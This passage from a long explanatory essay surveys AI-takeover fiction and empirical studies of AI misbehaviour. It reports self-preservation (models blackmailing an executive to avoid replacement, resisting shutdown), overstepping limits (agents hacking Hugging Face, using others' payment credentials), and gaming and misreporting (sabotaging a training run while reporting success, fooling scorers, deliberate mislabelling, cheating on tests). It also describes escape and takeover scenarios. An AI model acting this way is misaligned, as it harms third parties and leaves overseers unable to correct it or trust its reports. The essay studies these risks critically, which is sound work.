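*Universal Paperclips* is the closest to the philosophers' arguments because Lantz based it on Bostrom's thought experiment. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip, wins people's trust with useful work such as curing cancer, and then uses that trust to take control. A player who only wants the paperclip count to rise ends up acting as Bostrom's machine does.

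The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* plan badly. They kill almost everyone before learning how to make more robots, and only later find out that the instructions were burned.

### Why fiction is poor evidence

Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, define the fallacy of that name as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected to write fiction. They trace the term to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky. *The Terminator* can influence which questions people ask about AI even though they know it didn't happen. Someone who starts from Skynet may ask whether computers could come to hate us, but never ask whether a computer could kill us without hating us.

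People are also wrong to dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film. Films have been made about real dangers, such as asteroid strikes and pandemics.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) warned of a related *good-story bias*. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of disasters that make good stories and underestimate the probability of dull ones. There are few films about disasters that kill everyone quickly and without warning, because they leave the characters nothing to do.

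Stories also tend to give machines human motives, because audiences understand those motives. Čapek's robots resent their masters, and AM hates people for giving it a powerful mind and no way to use it. A paperclip maximizer would feel neither. This criticism was stronger in 2007 than it is now, because language models learn to act out human characters, including resentful ones.

A plot also needs suspense, so the two sides have to be fairly evenly matched. In *The Terminator*, human survivors eventually beat Skynet after years of fighting. A superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be unlikely to leave an army of survivors. But the films may be less misleading about a weaker AI, which might start a war and lose.

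Mistaking vividness for likelihood is the hardest error to notice. Every added detail makes a story less probable but can make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher figure, even though its scenario required the same suspension and an invasion as well.

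If a story has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

This calculation doesn't refute every detailed story. The steps may depend on each other. If the first is 80% likely and each later step is 95% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50% chance. The ending can also be much more likely than any particular way of reaching it. Ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 2% chance, would together give it about an 18% chance.

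### Sable

Yudkowsky named the fallacy, but he has also written a story about AI. In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares describe an AI called Sable, which a company sets to work overnight on hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants if its makers didn't control it. It hides its plans, smuggles a copy of itself out of the company, and later releases a virus that gives people cancer. Governments give AI more and more computing power to search for cures, and eventually everyone dies.

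Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one possible path and don't expect events to follow it. They are confident only about the ending, just as someone watching a beginner play a chess program can't predict the program's moves but knows it will win.

The Sable story is a good answer to people who can't see how a computer program could hurt anyone, because a possible story is enough to show them how. But it is a poor argument that its ending is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares chose every step, including an overnight leap in ability and the absence of any rival AI strong enough to interfere. Readers who expect several companies to make gradual progress can find the rest of the plot believable and still reject the story. The real proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, took weeks rather than a night, and nothing like Sable's escape followed. That counts against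 the story as a forecast, which it was never meant to be, but has little bearing on the claim about who would win.

### AI 2027

A story with dates in it is easier to check. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, might build a superintelligence. They write that their goal was "predictive accuracy".

In the story, OpenBrain's AIs are close to doing all of its programming by early 2027, and China steals the company's leading model. The AIs speed up research on their own successors, and within about a year the company's AIs are far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company staff then votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to carry on, the AIs design their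 successors to share their own goals, robots build more robots, and people are only nominally in charge. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Unlike Čapek's robots, they wait until they're sure they can survive on their own. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer method, which works.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, co-author Eli Lifland explains that they wrote it because people often said an AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. A concrete story also gives critics something definite to disagree with and reaches readers who wouldn't finish an abstract argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

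Lifland accepts that detail makes a story less likely. The team had to give the AIs some final goal, so they had the AIs come to value the usual instrumental goals for their own sake. He recalls giving this outcome about a 10–20% chance. The motive that leads to everyone's death is therefore one of the least certain parts of the plot, although other motives could produce the same ending.

He also points out that a story can be too cautious. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next event will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%, so a five-year story that leaves it out is improbable.

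The team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had more than two or three months to make the AI safe, but couldn't produce one that seemed realistic to them. Their failure is useful evidence of how they view politics, but weaker evidence about the world, because history has often gone in ways that nobody managed to describe beforehand.

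Critics have attacked both the scenario's form and its forecasts. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, called it a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a January 2026 *Guardian* report. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks that AIs would need far more practical skill to cope with the real world's complexity and that society is slow to change.

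In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that the tasks AIs complete in real work are much shorter than the scenario projected. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete internally at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied. Naam thinks forecasters went wrong by relying on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to grade them.

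### How the predictions have fared

The authors now work at a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, and have graded their own predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress up to the end of 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most qualitative predictions on schedule. The last two rows of the table come from the group's August 2026 update.

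| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025, AI agents that run errands struggle to find users | Correct |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| The best AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months, among American companies |
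| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| In mid-2026, China's government merges its AI projects | No sign of it |

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It counted its forecast of public attention to AI as its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen to measure attention showed no rise. It suspects, though, that the survey was a poor choice.

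When the authors published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they moved them later still during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November, when METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with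 the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, saying it could help competitors. So outsiders can't check the estimate, and Naam's data from two other companies count against it.

This is a respectable record for a story that its critics called science fiction. But the predictions whose dates have passed are about money, benchmarks and the speed of research. They give some reason to trust the story's forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but very little reason to trust its account of what an AI will want in 2030.

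### Can stories make an AI misbehave?

Developers train language models on much of the internet, which includes stories about murderous machines and essays about why a real AI might become one. If a model learns from this text that AIs deceive people and resist shutdown, it may act that way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four small language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in what their training text contained about AI.

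Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the total. They trained the other two models on ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra documents that AIs had written for the experiment. The extra documents for one of these models showed AIs behaving badly, and those for the other showed AIs behaving well. They included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

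Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option always offered something useful, such as resources or survival. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. One question is based on *AI 2027*, a story in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to build a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. The model has to say what it would do in a similar position.

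The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect would spread beyond those situations.

| What the model learned from | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
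| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the extra bad examples moved the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. They had no effect on the other questions. This is weak evidence that stories about evil AI make a model prefer evil. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, because that effect was large and spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

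All four models then went through the same post-training to become assistants. When Tice and colleagues also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour made bad choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find it easier to train a model out of bad behaviour if its pre-training data contained many examples of it. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pre-training, the harm lasted.

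These models are far weaker than commercial ones, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The test questions measure which of two actions a model picks, not what it would do over a long task. The filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The good examples also didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment, the hostility that training on insecure code can cause.

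### What Anthropic has said about science fiction

In tests, some of Anthropic's models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company wrote on X that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

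In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more careful explanation, attributing the behavior mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model was working on its own with access to email. They think that the model, lacking training for this situation, treated it as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often in one of their tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

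The researchers then tried using fiction as a remedy. They had an AI generate roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration explains its reasons. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, with an emphasis on stories like these, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further training with rewards.

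Training on text other than fiction also worked. About three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma did as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. Explanations seemed to matter most. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI merely declining to misbehave when tempted, its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values.

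The success of good stories doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without the science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to this test and did behave better, but it was far smaller, and the filtering removed much more than science fiction.

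Even complete success would leave other dangers. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. An AI that had never come across a story about robots could still have an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown.

Developers could try to keep harmful stories out of training text, but they can't rely on screening to do it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Adding good examples also worked much better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment. In many of those examples, the AI considers a harmful action and decides against it, so the text has to describe the harmful option.

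## Do real AI systems seek survival, resources and power?

The blackmail that Anthropic traced partly to science fiction looks like self-preservation, the simplest of Omohundro's drives, but a language model could resist shutdown for several reasons. It may need to keep running to finish its task, it may be playing the part of a threatened AI, or training may have taught it that breaking rules earns a better score. Researchers can sometimes tell which reason applies by changing one detail of the situation and repeating the test.

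| Why the model does it | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
| As a means to its task | The action no longer helps with the task |
| As part of a role | The situation no longer resembles that kind of story |
| To game a grader | The score no longer depends on it |

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, also gives clues. But it is incomplete, and the reasons in it sometimes don't match what the model does.

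### The blackmail experiment

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, 16 models played Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company. In the main version, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the company's emails that management now wants a more global outlook. An executive, Kyle, plans to replace Alex later that day with a system that shares this outlook. Alex also reads that Kyle is having an affair.

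Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers removed the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board was unreachable, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. The table shows some of the results from 100 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
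| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small addition to the instructions raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate to 12%. These figures don't estimate how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real office, because the researchers were looking for a situation that would produce bad behaviour. The researchers report that the models generally preferred ethical methods when any were available.

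Anthropic then tested the two pressures on Alex separately. Some models misbehaved when Alex faced only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between its goals and the company's. No model misbehaved when the emails promised that nobody would replace Alex and its goals didn't conflict with the company's.

When Alex faces a conflict of goals but no threat, its own survival isn't at stake, which suggests that its actions are a means to completing its task. Claude Sonnet 3.6 seemed to reason this way in one demonstration. It listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks, and rejected doing nothing because its mission would fail.

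That explanation fits less well when Alex faced replacement without a conflict of goals. In this version, Alex had no special goal, and its replacement was a better system with the same priorities. An AI that wanted to survive only to get its work done should have welcomed such a successor. The models that misbehaved anyway may have had some preference for staying in operation, or they may have been playing a character who did. Role-playing is plausible because the affair and the race against the clock resemble a thriller plot, and because Claude behaved worse in one such test when the AI had another name, as the previous section mentioned.

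In another version, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, which counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers didn't control what Claude concluded. In some runs, it might have read the emails more carefully, and so both noticed that they were artificial and reconsidered blackmail.

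Gaming a grader is the least likely explanation, since Alex had no score to improve. The misbehaviour could still have come from rewards in earlier training. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller model through a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training. Its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which fits their view that the tendency came from pre-training.

### What newer models do

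Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5 can't have learned about the test from the published study, because Anthropic had finished the model's pre-training before the study came out. Later models could have learned about it.

A perfect score on one test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented situations similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

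In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new kinds of trouble in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to a planned training run because the run would remove a model's ability to say it withdraws consent. Its manager has overruled it and restricted where it can post.

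Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 attempts, 11 of them secretly. In one, it set up the training so that it would change nothing, reported that everything had gone well, and disclosed this only when the manager asked pointed questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once in 20 attempts, and ten other models never did so in 200 combined attempts. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the run in 13 of 20 attempts but told the team each time.

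Gemini used sabotage as a means to an end it had adopted for itself, which was to protect what it took to be another model's interests. It was not trying to avoid being replaced or to gain a higher score. It may have been performing for evaluators, since it said in 12 of the 20 attempts that the scenario might be a test. But voicing that suspicion made little difference to how often it secretly sabotaged the run, which it did in seven of those 12 attempts and in four of the other eight.

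A second experiment gives much clearer evidence about motive. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. Each model only had to say whether Claude had followed the order, and the correct answer was always no. In the instructions, the researchers warned that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse such orders.

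Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When Lynch and colleagues changed the instructions so that a "compliant" mark would have the same effect, its error rate fell to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both versions, so the expected effect on training must have caused most of the errors.

This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, in which an agent protects its goals from change. The fit is inexact because the instructions didn't specify whether the training would affect the judge itself or some other Claude model. In their reasoning, some judges mentioned protecting their own development, and some objected only that future models would become too obedient. Role-play can't easily explain the difference between the two versions, since both cast the model as a judge in the same training process. But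 it could explain where the values came from, since a model acting as a principled assistant may use a false label to get what that character wants.

When Lynch and colleagues gave the judges the honest option of declining, Claude judges usually took it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 27% of cases. In the original version, without that option, models from other developers made far fewer errors, at 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap may reflect the choice of transcripts more than differences between the models, because Lynch and colleagues had picked causes that Claude cares about.

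### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested self-preservation more directly in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test in which a model worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

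Some leading models resisted shutdown. The simplest explanation is that a model can't answer the remaining questions once it is off, just as Russell's robot can't fetch coffee once it is off. If so, the models resisted in order to finish the task.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain much of the result. If a model is told to finish its questions and then learns of a shutdown that would prevent this, it has to guess which matters more to its user. An employee with a report due at five might work through a fire drill for the same reason, without any general objection to leaving the building. Telling the model plainly that the shutdown takes priority would test this explanation. The model should then comply if it had only misunderstood, but not if it wanted to finish regardless.

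*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will too unless developers intervene, and that some of those will resist even when doing so leads to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiment supports the first. Supporting the third requires evidence that a model would keep resisting when the instructions were clear and the stakes were enormous, which an experiment based on a quiz can't provide.

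### Agents competing for a workspace

AI agents can fight over resources they have to share. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put three groups of Claude agents on one virtual machine. Each group had to rewrite the same kind of software in a different programming language. The groups' instructions conflicted, and they began attacking one another to control the workspace.

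This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The groups had different goals but needed the same resource, and nobody had told them to fight. The attacks were a means of completing the task, and a simple way to confirm this would be to give each group its own machine and see whether the attacks stopped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that such encounters will become common as agents take on more work in shared code and markets.

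ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which several Claude agents competed for both resources and good evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Anthropic also saw agents hide their own bad behaviour from the evaluation and make other agents' results look worse. The rival could have been an obstacle to Mythos 5's work, its score or both, so we can't infer the motive from the shutdown alone.

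### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

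The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise required an agent to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used to do this.

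OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent given an impossible exercise set up a message board that other agents could find. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, agents had a way to produce the secret data for any exercise without solving it.

The agents kept going because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, alter the records of their own actions or make a false solution look real. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work. METR believes OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

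Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that agents most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular exercises, or access to more computers and accounts. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The attack was both reward hacking and instrumental convergence. The goal was a passing grade, and information, allies and access to other people's systems were means of getting one.

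But some agents volunteered to end their own runs early so that the others could see how the scorer responded. Many of the agents that took such risks had already seen the secret data and thought they would fail whatever they did, so peace was worth almost nothing to them in the takeover inequality. An agent with an impossible exercise was in a similar position, because it could not pass by honest work but might pass by even a desperate scheme.

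Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* put much of the blame on the exercises. One notes that METR estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as intended, and that the instructions had already told the agents to hack. All or nearly all the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks, which supports this view. But the exercises don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway. At least one agent called the attack malicious activity and didn't take part.

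The best test of motive would be to rerun the agents with a scorer they knew made no such check, or with exercises they could solve. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the prototype and locked it away. The evidence about motive comes from what the agents wrote and where they directed their efforts, which agree in this case.

OpenAI also restricted the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the result. Some commenters conclude that the investigation should not be called independent. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it says the report discloses every other removal that was important to its conclusions. A more specific worry is that METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and used OpenAI's own models for much of the reading. One of them described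 an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive, so the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people deserves more caution than the count of messages.

### When Claude reached the real internet

In an assessment of four of its own incidents, Anthropic explains that Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organizations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

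Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published harmful software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. To publish the software it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a phone number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and stopped looking for money.

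Money was a means here, because the search ended as soon as a free alternative turned up. A paperclip maximizer would have kept any money it found, since it could always use more. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that Claude had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide the evidence.

It is harder to tell whether Claude knew that it was harming real people. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, but it has since withdrawn that judgement after replaying parts of the record with small changes.

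Making it clearer that the internet was real led Mythos 5 to mention possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It backed down only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was reckless about the consequences.

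The same method changed the interpretation of the other models' behavior. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the episode, so stopping may have been luck rather than good character. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so its behavior was at least partly a mistake about permission.

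Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. That was true, so the result doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

AI agents can also put pressure on people outside hacking exercises. Lynch and colleagues mention one that wrote code for matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer rejected its contribution, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. The article was a means to getting the code accepted, but the agent may also have been imitating the aggrieved programmers who are common on the internet, and one episode can't show which mattered more.

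According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what motives led to the worst ones and what training produced those motives.

### How often do models cheat?

Most cheating is much less dramatic than an attack on another company. For example, a model that can't fix a program may alter the test that checks it. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its evaluations of what models can do (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

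In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many models, based on 25 scenarios in which an agent can get a good score without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* give these figures.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
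| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The motive is easier to identify here than in the blackmail experiment, because a model that cheats gets the score without doing the work. Gray Swan thinks models often learn to cheat in training. The amount of cheating varies widely between companies, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over it.

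Even an agent that rarely cheats is likely to do so at least once if it has enough opportunities. If it cheats on 0.8% of them, independently each time, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, shows more signs of recognizing tests than the model before it, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, it may cheat more at work than Gray Swan's figure implies.

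Cheating of this kind rarely requires power. An agent that can edit the test it has to pass doesn't need allies or stolen passwords. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for both because they thought their easy cheat wouldn't work. So how much power a score-seeking agent wants depends partly on how hard its grader is to fool. A stricter grader could lead some agents to seek more power, unless training also makes them less willing to cheat.

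### METR's judgement of the risk

None of these systems came close to a takeover. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. ITmedia reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", partly because of what Mythos 5 had done in tests.

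Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Some might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, perhaps to reduce the monitoring they face. Such a model could look safer and less capable in the assessment than it is.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. In October 2026 it reviewed the misalignment part of the August assessment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good values. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi sums up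 the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

METR called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If models' limited ability is the main protection, Anthropic would have to reassess the risk for each more capable model, using methods that might miss an increase.

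## Where do the classic models mislead about present systems?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for information and allies, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. But at least one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, which doesn't fit the picture of a machine that pursues one goal regardless of anything else. That picture predates capable language models by years. It relies on many assumptions about an AI's goals, rationality and rivals, some of which fit present systems badly.

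### One fixed goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticizes the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says that models pick up a wide range of human-like motives in pre-training, and that post-training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal. He adds that post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its own method.

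One of his examples is hard to explain with a fixed goal. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating because it would help researchers find faults in the tasks. That invitation would have given an agent that wanted only a high score no reason to behave better elsewhere.

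Marks and colleagues also explain models through the characters they play, but they are unsure that the character explains everything. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and broke off just before the result. One task was to calculate dice odds, and the other was to plan how to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same network before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. So the assistant's preferences had affected words that were meant to be the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles where those preferences reside.

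Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users talking. The model might learn to try out different characters and stay with whichever one a user responds to. The system as a whole would then work toward a long conversation, even if none of the characters wanted one. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to make such goals more likely. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they didn't find that personas became a worse guide to behaviour.

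Amodei drops the assumption that an AI pursues a single goal, but he still isn't confident that AI is safe. He suggests that a model might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game which it wins by eliminating the other players. Or it might have learned a power-hungry personality from fiction. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be persistent and some destructive, and that more capable models could do more damage. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that nearly every AI will seek power, but it offers much less guidance on what to look for.

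### Must a capable agent be a maximizer?

The usual reason given for expecting capable agents to maximize expected utility is that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose a shopping program prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit it prefers. A trader could keep offering it these swaps forever, collecting a penny each time. Developers would remove such a weakness, so by this argument capable agents will end up ranking everything on one scale.

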